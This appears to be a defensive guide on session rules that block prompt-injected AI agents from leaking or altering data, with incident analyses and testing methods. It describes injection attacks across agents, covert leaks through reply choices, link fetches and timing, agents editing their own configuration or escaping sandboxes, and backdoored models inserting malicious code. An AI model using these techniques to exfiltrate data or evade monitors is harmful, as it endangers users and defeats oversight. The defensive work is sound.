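*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports anyone can write. For each report, a new helper with no project files or network access reads the text, and a program accepts only one of three words as the helper's answer. A hostile report can therefore pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per call to the main agent, provided that the main agent never opens the report itself and that delays and failures reveal nothing more.

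*AgentSys* (2026) lets helpers return richer answers as structured data, which a program checks against a predefined format. Any free-text field in that format therefore weakens the protection.

Many helpers return a written report. A report that can repeat what the page said can also repeat the page's instructions, and the main agent is likely to trust the report more than the page. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that injections passed in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a system of six agents. Those messages never passed through the filters on incoming content.

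### Passing flags between agents

A team of agents can carry out the sequence in log B even if each agent follows the both-flags rule. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes a coordinator that directs a data agent and a messenger agent. The data agent reads public records containing an injection that changes the coordinator's plan. The coordinator then asks the data agent for private records and passes them to the messenger, which sends them out.

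| Agent | Its own flags | Flags if messages carry labels | Can it send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data agent | U, P | U, P | No |
| Coordinator | None | U, P | No |
| Messenger | None | U, P | Yes |

The messenger hasn't opened anything, so its own flags are false and the rule allows the email. As with notes, the fix is to have each message carry the sender's flags and have the recipient add them to its own. A new helper also has to start with the flags of the agent that created it, as an isolated branch does.

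More sophisticated protection for each agent doesn't remove the need for this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* connected three agents that each ran CaMeL: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained an injection. The injection didn't change the first two agents' plans, but it added a step to the notification agent's plan to email the applicants' details to an outsider. Writing the plan first didn't protect this agent, because the untrusted data arrived as part of its instructions.

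When auto mode is on, Claude Code checks a helper's work twice, once when the main agent delegates the task and again when the helper returns its result. According to Anthropic, the first check can refuse the task, but the second can only add a warning. InfoQ (2026) reports that the second check examines everything the helper did. A warning leaves the decision to the main model, whereas a program that passes on the flags can block a later email even if nobody noticed the injection.

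### More agents, less label creep, more links to monitor

Passing flags between agents can cause label creep by spreading the flags through the whole team. Gregory and colleagues simulated how the number and arrangement of agents affect this spread. They generated tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive and assigned the calls to agents. Any agent that received sensitive data, even just to pass it on, kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They then measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under that label.

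Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 reduced this share, because each agent handled less of the task and so had fewer chances to pick up the label. Direct links also helped, since data didn't have to pass through other agents. But if every agent is linked to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 have 190.

The common arrangement with a central coordinator needs far fewer links, but the coordinator picks up labels from everything it forwards. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher than in an ideal arrangement with direct links wherever the task needed them. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread of labels in every arrangement.

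The simulation didn't run any language models, and it counted labelled calls instead of failed tasks. Its results are therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting how much work a rule would block. For the office assistant, the results support giving one agent the salary and contract folders and leaving public research to another.

They also assume that an agent reads everything it forwards, but a developer can design the system so that it doesn't. If the program gives the coordinator only a variable name for the data, as FIDES does, the coordinator can send the data to the right agent without reading it or taking on its label.

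## What a session rule cannot prevent

The session rule stops an injection from making the office assistant send private data through an outbound call, provided the developer has labelled every tool correctly, the monitor sees every call, and saved notes and messages between agents carry their flags. But some attacks don't need an outbound call, some work through the user, and some leak data through choices that the rule permits. A session can also go wrong when no outsider has written anything in it.

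### Attacks that send nothing

In log D, the user again asks for a summary of the supplier's page, but this time the hidden text gets the assistant to delete the contract terms.

| Call in log D | Outbound? | U | P | Both-flags rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fetch_page` (supplier's page) | Yes | True | False | Allow |
| `delete_file` (contract terms) | No | True | False | Allow |

The U rule and the P rule also allow the deletion, because all three rules block only outbound calls. Altering data can be worse than deleting it. If the assistant could edit documents, instructions on the page could make it replace a supplier's bank account number in the company's records, and the company might not notice until it had paid the wrong account.

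Meta's Agents Rule of Two seems to cover this case, because its property C includes changing state as well as communicating. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised the rule for this, then objected that Meta's diagram marked the overlap between A (untrustworthy inputs) and C as "safe", even though an agent with only those two properties can still do harm. He also noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

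Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore make only changes that don't matter, such as those in a sandbox isolated from production systems. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg reads the Rule of Two as forbidding log D. The company's documents are a sensitive system, so an assistant that can delete them has both B and C and may not also read web pages. Any change that could seriously hurt the user likewise requires access to something that matters, so for such changes the rule amounts to "no harmful change after untrusted content". A developer who implements B as the flag P will miss this case, because P records only whether the session has taken in private data, which never happens in log D.

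To close the gap, the developer can add the inventory's fourth column, for tools that change things, and one more line to the monitor:

```
if label.changes and new_U: return BLOCK
```

With this change check, the monitor covers every call that sends data out or changes something important. The check does not depend on P, because a deletion does the same damage whether or not the session contains private data. It also blocks a lot of ordinary work.

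| Session | Both-flags rule | With the change check |
|---|---|---|
| Read a web page, then delete the file its hidden text names | Allow | Block |
| Read a web page, then delete a draft the user names | Allow | Block |
| Read the inbox, then save an invoice to a folder | Allow | Block |
| Read the inbox, then add a meeting to the user's calendar | Allow | Block |
| Read the contract terms, then delete an old draft | Allow | Allow |
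| Read a public web page, then email a summary of it | Allow | Allow |

The last row also allows phishing emails. The U rule would stop them, but in Costa and colleagues' tests, a comparable rule reduced an agent's completion rate on banking tasks by more than half.

Making a change reversible is often better than blocking it. `delete_file` could move documents to a bin that the agent can't empty, and an editing tool could keep old versions. The user would still have to notice the damage in time, so this works better for a missing document than for an altered account number.

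### Harm through the user

When both flags are set, the assistant can still answer the user, who may then act on the answer where the monitor can't observe them. For example, the supplier's page could make the assistant falsely report, without making any forbidden call, that the supplier accepts the company's payment terms, and the user might sign on that basis.

Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence" results of injection that the Rule of Two doesn't address. OpenAI warns on its help page for Lockdown Mode, which Willison quotes, that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of a response. The harm depends on what the user does next, and acting on a wrong payment term could cost more than leaking the right one.

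The user can also send data out unknowingly. Suppose the assistant has read both the contract terms and the supplier's page, and the hidden text makes it end its answer with a link to "the full comparison". The link's address contains the company's prices. The assistant makes no outbound call, but when the user clicks the link, the browser sends the prices to the attacker's server.

Once both flags are set, the developer can treat the answer itself as outbound and have the program remove images and links from it, except for addresses that the user typed. Showing the full address is weaker protection, because few people would recognise encoded prices in it.

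Removing links doesn't stop the assistant from giving bad advice. It could tell the user to paste the terms into a form on the supplier's site, or to run a command that uploads them. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and people may be even less careful with advice from their own assistant. The program can at least show, above the answer, a list of the outside sources the session has read, so the user has a reason to check the answer.

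*Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly digest from the security company Adversa AI, describes a July 2026 attack based on a flaw that the company's own researchers found in the code editor Cursor. A link could open a dialog asking the user to approve the installation of an MCP server, with enough blank space in the text to push the malicious command out of view. A session rule would not have stopped this, because the link and the user's click started the installation without a tool call from the agent.

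### Leaks through permitted choices and timing

Suppose the developer exempts eight standard replies, such as an acknowledgement or a request for more time, from the both-flags rule. Their wording is fixed, so they can't contain private data. But the assistant's choice among them can still depend on private data.

A user has told an assistant the most their company would pay a supplier, an amount between $0 and $80,000. Hidden text in the supplier's email assigns a different reply to each $10,000 band. The supplier learns from the assistant's reply which band contains the company's limit.

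A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so a reply that picks one of eight carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each further reply can divide the remaining band into eight again.

| Replies sent | Possible sequences | Bits | Width of the remaining band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | $1,250 |
| 3 | 512 | 9 | About $156 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 12 | About $20 |

These are maximums for each number of replies, and the supplier learns less if the model makes mistakes with the code. Sending nothing is a ninth option, which raises the first choice to about 3.2 bits. If each reply can be sent only once, all eight can still be sent in 8! = 40,320 orders, or about 15.3 bits.

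Whether such a leak matters depends on the secret. Two replies reveal enough about the price limit to be useful in a negotiation, whereas revealing a random 128-bit access key would take 43 replies. The developer can limit the number of replies or, better, have the assistant choose the reply in a session that has read the supplier's email but no private data, so that the choice can't depend on the secret.

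Ayush Paul's attack on Claude also relied on permitted choices. The agent spelled out personal details by following links, each of which stood for a letter. With 26 letters, each link it followed could carry up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. Paul's site showed the links only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, and presented them as a way for AI assistants to authenticate themselves (Willison, 2026).

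The both-flags rule would have stopped this attack if the monitor had counted every link fetch as outbound. Claude's memories of past conversations would have set the P flag from the start, and the first page it fetched would have set the U flag. Anthropic's tool exempted links found on pages the agent had already fetched, and the rule would have failed if the developer had made the same exemption in the monitor.

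Timing can leak data even if every outbound call is identical. Suppose the office assistant starts a new session every hour by fetching the supplier's page, and each session waits for the previous one to finish. A hijacked session that has read the contract terms can't send anything, but it can keep rereading files so that the next session starts late. The supplier's server records the delay. If it can distinguish eight delays, each one carries three bits, for a total of up to 72 bits a day.

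The flags don't help here, because the next session is new and fetches only a public page. The developer can prevent this leak by starting sessions at fixed times and ending any that overrun.

### Malicious users and honest mistakes

An employee might ask the assistant to open the salary sheet and email it to a private address. The assistant might also make a mistake, such as attaching the company's profit margins to an email that should contain only the contract terms. In both cases U can stay false, because neither requires the session to contain text from an outsider.

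| Chain | U rule | P rule | Both-flags rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee has the assistant email the salaries to a private address | Allow | Block | Allow |
| The assistant sends the profit margins by mistake | Allow | Block | Allow |
| The assistant makes the same mistake after reading a web page | Block | Block | Block |
| An employee has the assistant delete the contract terms | Allow | Allow | Allow |

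Only the P rule reliably blocks the leaks, but it also blocks log A, where the user legitimately sends the contract terms. The U rule and the both-flags rule stop the third chain only because the assistant happened to read a web page first. A list of permitted readers on each document works better than any of the three rules. If the supplier may read the contract terms but not the profit margins, the program can allow log A and block the mistake, whatever else the assistant has read in the session.

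An employee who is allowed to open the salary sheet can usually leak it without the assistant's help. The greater danger is that the assistant has access the employee lacks. If it uses a company-wide account, someone who can't open the sheet can ask the assistant to open it. The assistant should therefore have only the permissions of the person it is working for. Meta likewise describes the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, the principle of giving each program only the access it needs.

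None of the three rules prevents accidental damage, and the change check helps only if U is already set. Willison treats an agent that deletes the wrong files or clears a production database as a separate problem from injection, and worries more about injection. Backups help with both. A model that judges each command, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can also catch some accidents, because it doesn't need an outsider's text as a warning sign.

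### Would a session rule have stopped the attacks of July 2026?

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways in about ten days in July 2026. *¿Está su asistente de IA de su lado?* (RT en Español, 2026) lists them as a forged click, false memories planted by email, a poisoned model, and leaks through connectors that change. Labels on saved memories address the false memories. Adversa AI covers several more attacks from the same month. The table shows how the rules would have handled eight of these attacks. It omits those on memory and the Cursor dialog described above.

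| Attack | Both-flags rule | With the change check |
|---|---|---|
| A forged click has Claude for Chrome read the user's email | Allows the read, blocks a later send | Same |
| A link creates a ChatGPT agent under an attacker's control | Works only if the platform imposes it on every agent | Same |
| A web page makes AWS Kiro rewrite its own configuration | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Hostile search results make Cursor overwrite part of its sandbox | Allows it | Blocks it |
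| Terminal output leaks data | Works only if printing counts as outbound | Same |
| An outsider's data poses as trusted metadata | Blocks theft, allows other harm | Blocks clicks and commands labelled as changes |
| A connector changes after approval | Works only if someone updates its labels | Same |
| A poisoned model writes flaws into code | Allows it | Allows it |

The forged click, which the security company Manifold demonstrated on Anthropic's browser extension, is an exception to Adversa AI's claim that the entry point was always content that the agent read. According to The Hacker News (2026), the extension starts one of nine preset tasks when the user clicks a certain button on Anthropic's site. Three of the tasks read the user's email, latest document or calendar. The extension doesn't check whether a person made the click, so another installed extension that can run scripts on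 the site can fake one.

By default, the user still has to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs silently. Manifold reported the flaw in May, and The Hacker News found that the version current in mid-July still had it. A session monitor would treat the forged task as the user's own request. Reading the inbox would set both flags, so the both-flags rule would stop the agent from sending the emails anywhere, but it wouldn't prevent the unauthorised read. To prevent that, the extension itself has to reject fake clicks.

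In the ChatGPT attack, the attacker controlled the whole agent. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes how a flaw in the agent-building tool let a phishing link create an agent with access to every application the victim had already connected. According to Adversa AI, the new agent ran with approvals turned off. An attacker who can turn off approvals could probably also turn off a session rule, unless the platform controlled it. The platform would also have to treat the new agent's instructions as untrusted, because otherwise U would start as false. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

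The attack on Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, shows why a rule against theft may also need to restrict what the agent can change. Tiny hidden text on a web page made the agent edit its own settings file, which then started the attacker's MCP server with the developer's privileges. That server could read and send files without making any calls visible to the monitor, so the rule could no longer guarantee against theft.

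Adversa AI also summarises a study of seven sandbox escapes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agents usually wrote files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later ran, rather than breaking out directly. The change check would prevent this if the agent had read untrusted content first, but it would also stop a coding agent from writing files after reading a web page, which would leave the agent with little use. A narrower version could protect only settings and files that other programs run automatically.

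The terminal leak that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found on macOS used an unlabelled outbound channel. An injection made the agent print control codes, which caused the terminal program to look up internet addresses containing the data. The agent itself made no network request, so the developer would have had to label printing as outbound.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes malicious data that imitates information the agent trusts, such as a record of where a message came from. This data led browser agents to click where the attacker chose and coding agents to run the attacker's code. The disguise wouldn't affect the session's U flag, because the program sets it according to which tool returned the text. But the both-flags rule would still allow clicks and commands that the developer hadn't labelled as outbound.

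Connectors, which link an agent to outside applications, can change and leave their labels outdated. PromptArmor tracked connectors on Claude and ChatGPT from mid-May to the end of June and found changes in 37% of them. The changes included new tools and permission to edit or delete data, and usually came without notice or a new request for consent. They create a risk, but the findings don't show that anyone exploited them.

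No session rule would have stopped the poisoned model, because the attacker tampered with it before the session began. Katie Paxton-Fear, of the security company Semgrep, planted a backdoor in an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. According to ThreatCluster, this took ten training examples and cost less than $100. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes similar models that behaved normally in tests on other tasks but inserted malicious code every time someone asked them to change the Linux kernel.

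A deployer who doesn't trust a model could start every session with U set. The both-flags rule would then become the P rule and stop the model from sending private data out. That rule would still let the model write flawed code, while the change check would stop it from writing any code.

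## Testing whether the rule holds and what it breaks

A session rule can fail because of a wrong label, a call the monitor never sees or a bug in its code. Some tests for these failures need no language model, and they should come first because they take the fewest resources. The developer replays recorded calls through the monitor, then uses a test program to simulate a fully hijacked model, and only then attacks the real agent.

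### Replaying calls without a model

In the first test, the developer feeds recorded calls to the monitor without running the tools and compares its verdicts with the correct ones. The developer should replay log B's three calls in all six orders, because the faulty ordered rule also blocks the original sequence and fails only when `read_file` comes before `fetch_page`. If the monitor allows one page fetch after a private read, it should block `send_email` in the two orders where that call comes last and allow it in the other four.

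Longer logs have too many possible orders to test, since even ten calls can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. But a monitor with two flags has only four states. The developer can put it in each state, propose a call to each of the assistant's five tools, and check the verdict and the new flags. These 20 checks, plus a few for tools whose label depends on their arguments, cover sequences of any length, provided the monitor uses only the flags and the current call. Parallel calls, failed calls, unlabelled tools and notes that a later session loads need their own test cases.

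### A test program in place of the model

Next, the developer replaces the model with a program that acts as though every injection works. The program does the user's task until it receives an outsider's text. From then on, it tries every tool and every argument it can construct to send a planted secret to a server the tester controls. If it misbehaved earlier, the both-flags rule would correctly allow some of its emails, and the test would count them as failures.

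A real model can also only propose calls, so this test doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. However, it covers only the variations the tester thought of. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) checked 33 harmful variants of tool calls against four monitors. Some added a second recipient to a permitted one, and others used a file path that led out of the permitted folder.

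| Monitor | Harmful variants allowed |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 of 33 |
| Stricter checks on arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Only the permissions the task needs, plus limits on confidential data | 1 of 33 |

Tests with real models didn't show the difference between the simple and stricter checks. With a small model, attacks got past the simple check in 10% of runs and the stricter one in 9%. With a larger model, the rates were 21% and 22%. The attacks in those runs didn't vary the arguments, so they never reached most of the holes. A session rule has the same weakness wherever a label depends on an argument, for example on whether an address belongs to the company.

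The program can also check the inventory. It puts a unique marker in the arguments of every tool that supposedly can't send data, and the tester watches for the marker on the network.

### Attacking the real agent

Attacks on the real agent can reveal channels that nobody thought to label and show what the agent does after a block. The tester runs the agent in a closed network where every outside address leads to a recording server, and plants a different secret in each run. The server should log name lookups as well as emails and web requests, because the terminal leak of July 2026 used lookups.

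The tester should count a leak whenever data left the network, whatever the agent reports. In the link preview experiment by Lan and colleagues, the agent's answers rarely gave any sign of the theft. The secret may be encoded when it leaves, so the tester should also examine every request the task didn't need.

Asking another model to judge the runs is risky, because an injection that fools the agent may fool the judge too. A program that checks what happened is safer, but its results also need to be verified. Aljumaily and colleagues had two people label 200 attack runs by hand, and each agreed with the program on at least 96% of them. The program tended to miss attempts in which the model had paraphrased the attacker's text.

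The tester should record blocked calls as well as leaks, to see whether the monitor or the model's own caution stopped the attacks. With the strictest of the four monitors in place, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%. The monitor therefore stopped most of the attacks.

### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a ready-made test of this kind. It has four settings, each with its own tools and stored data. A user task is a request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

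| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The current version has more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each pair, the attacker's text is in data that the agent has to read for the user's task. After the run, a program inspects the setting's data to see whether the agent did what the user or the attacker wanted. The benchmark reports three measures:

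- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
- utility under attack, the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker reaches their goal.

Each task also comes with a correct sequence of calls, which a developer can replay through a monitor without running a model. Some of the attackers' goals, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris, don't involve stealing data. A test of a both-flags rule should count these attacks separately, because the rule isn't meant to stop them.

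The original evaluation mainly used one fixed attack, a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any single attack, so they designed the benchmark to accept new attacks.

Many current models also resist the fixed attacks without any added defence, which is one reason *APPA* left AgentDojo out of its evaluation. If an attack fails against an unprotected agent, its failure against a protected one is not evidence that the defence works. Every attack test therefore needs a comparison run with the monitor off.

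### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker sees whether an attack worked, changes it and tries again. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used programs that generated attacks, scored them and improved the best ones, and ran a competition with over 500 participants.

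Attack success rates rose above 90% against most of the defences. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. It had held AgentDojo's fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a subset of the scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers between them succeeded every time.

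None of the 12 defences restricts tool calls according to where data came from, so these results don't show that session rules fail in the same way. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared both kinds of defence. Their program rewrites injections for AgentDojo and a related benchmark, learning only whether each attempt worked. It had six rounds per target. These are the AgentDojo results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

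| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifier that filters tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier that filters tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on calls, plus a model that judges instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, because rewording an injection doesn't change the labels on the data. The session flag U has the same advantage. But on four of the five models, CaMeL reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by more than any other defence did.

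An adaptive attack can also be too weak to be a good test. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attacked Progent, which checks each call against a policy that a model writes and updates. They designed injections to persuade that model to permit the harmful call. These succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed attack (4.2%), probably because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers, who work for a security vendor, acknowledge that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

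A developer who changes a rule after seeing an attack needs new attacks for the next test. *SPILLWAY* (2026), another defence for agents, added rules about addresses and changes of payee, and was then tested on two sets of 144 banking cases that hadn't been used to write the rules. By AgentDojo's check, one attack succeeded in the first set and none in the second. However, the attacks had been optimised against a different defence or an unprotected agent, so an attacker who targeted *SPILLWAY* itself might do better.

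### What zero successes can show

Suppose a test makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*.

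| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound (3/*n*) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,320 | 0.23% |

Rahman and Kim made 20 attempts at each kind of attack in their main tests, and many of their results were 0%. With only 20 attempts, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

The bound assumes independent attempts, but repeats of one task are not independent. *APPA*'s 1,320 protected episodes came from only 44 tasks. If every repeat of a task had the same outcome, there would be 44 independent attempts and the bound would be about 7%. The 60 runs behind each result in Trojan Hippo Bench came from 20 cases, which would raise the bound from 5% to 15% under the same assumption.

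Even a 0.23% success rate isn't safe against an attacker who can send the same email to 1,000 inboxes. If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9977¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

None of these bounds covers an attacker who adapts, because *p* is the success rate of attacks like those in the test. If one wording in a thousand always works, a test of 60 random wordings has a 94% chance of missing all such wordings, but an attacker who keeps searching until they find one can then use it every time.

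In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show how much a better attacker can change the result. They had 16 AI agents develop injections while sharing notes and their best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to get the target model to make a harmless call unrelated to the user's request. Three older Gemini models, used as attackers, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts per scenario. With no successes in 100 scenarios, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320.

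Kurakin and colleagues switched off all defences outside the model, so their experiment didn't test session rules. The two tests without a model check a monitor's verdicts directly, so attacks on the real agent are more useful for finding mistakes in the labels than for estimating a success rate.

### Removing labels and rules on purpose

A developer should assume that some labels are wrong and measure the resulting harm. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with 13 tasks and a compromised model that tries every attack available to it. They scored the worst unauthorised action in each run from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email and 10 for sending out confidential data.

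With all its rules in place, the strictest monitor reduced average harm from 10 to 0.69. The remaining attacks used actions that the task permitted, such as writing a false report. Removing rules at random raised average harm quickly, to 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being present and to 3.21 at 60%.

They also simulated a human reviewer. The system marks a session once it has read untrusted content, much like setting U, and then sends even moderately harmful calls from that session to the reviewer for approval. In the version below, the reviewer sees calls from unmarked sessions only if they would send out confidential data. The table shows average harm as the system fails to mark more of the sessions that have read untrusted content.

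| Sessions correctly marked | Strictest monitor, no reviewer | Strictest monitor with reviewer | Weaker monitor with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.32 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.33 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.92 |

As marks disappear, the reviewer prevents less harm, until only the monitor limits it. With the weaker monitor, the share of runs that ended in a severe action (severity 8 or above) rose from 1.5% to 7.7%. The share stayed at 1.7% when the reviewer saw every call of that severity, marked or not. Approval for the most dangerous calls therefore shouldn't depend on the marks.

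With a reviewer but no monitor, every run ended in a severe action because the compromised model kept sending requests until the reviewer made a mistake. Automatically refusing all requests after the first two reduced the share of runs ending in a severe action to 37.4%.

The researchers simulated the compromised model, the reviewer, the missing marks and the missing rules. The tests with real models covered only the monitors and some defences based on prompts and detection. These tests used fixed attacks and two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each defence had 156 attack runs per model. The strictest monitor's permissions also matched the list the researchers used to decide which actions were unauthorised, so its low harm score partly results from the test design.

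Losing a mark is worse under the both-flags rule, where the flags decide whether to block a call and not just whether to ask someone. The developer can measure this by deleting one "yes" at a time from the inventory and replaying the office assistant's 12 possible thefts. With one label per tool and the code shown earlier, the results are:

| Deleted label | Thefts that get through |
|---|---|
| `send_email` can send data out | 6 of 12 |
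| `fetch_page` can send data out | 6 of 12 |
| `read_file` returns private data | 4 of 12 |
| `read_inbox` returns private data | 4 of 12 |
| `read_file` returns outsiders' text | 1 of 12 |
| `read_inbox` returns outsiders' text | 1 of 12 |
| `fetch_page` returns outsiders' text | 0 of 12 |

The outbound labels matter most here, so they deserve the most careful checking. The last row shows zero only because both tools that read private data happen to return outsiders' text too, so they set U even if `fetch_page` doesn't. If the developer labels `read_file` by folder, reading the contract terms no longer sets U, and deleting the label in the last row lets log B through.

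### Measuring cost by type of task

An average can hide which work a rule has made impossible, as the seven task types in Trojan Hippo Bench showed. Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent is another example. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed under the fixed attack.

| Setting | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 47.5% | 20.8% |
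| Office work | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The average loss of 18 percentage points isn't typical of any of the three settings. In office work, the fixed attack never succeeded even without Progent, so the test showed a large loss there and no security benefit. The test used a small model and only eight user tasks per setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other agents.

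Attack success also varies by type of task. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify everything from those that leave the choice of action to outside content, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With the PIGuard filter in place, adaptive attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 17.3% of the time on fully specified requests and 54.2% on the others. A test made up mostly of fully specified requests would make such a filter look safer than it is.

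For the office assistant, the task types might be summarising a page, sending a named document, answering an email and filing an invoice. The developer should measure how often the agent completes each type with the rule on and off, and count the approvals each type needs. Replaying the correct calls for each task first, with the rule on, shows which tasks the rule makes impossible. If the agent fails at other tasks only when the rule is on, it is probably responding badly to blocked calls.

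A monitor's effect on task completion also depends on the model. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests without attacks, the strictest monitor raised the smaller model's completion rate from 50% to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised calls that the model made by mistake. The larger model completed 99% of tasks with or without the monitor.

### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

Someone who has to judge whether an agent is secure should ask the developer for:

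- the current inventory, including previews, memory and anything else that enters the context without a tool call;
- the monitor's verdict for every combination of flags and tool, produced by running the monitor;
- the test program's results, with the argument variants it tried and the network channels the tester recorded;
- for each attack on the real agent, the number of attempts, blocked calls and leaks, with the same attacks repeated while the monitor was off;
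- the number of different tasks and attacks behind any zero, whether the attackers knew the rule, and how many tries they had;
- results on attacks that the developer first used after the last change to the rule;
- the thefts that become possible when each label is missing;
- completion rates and approvals for each type of task, with the rule on and off.
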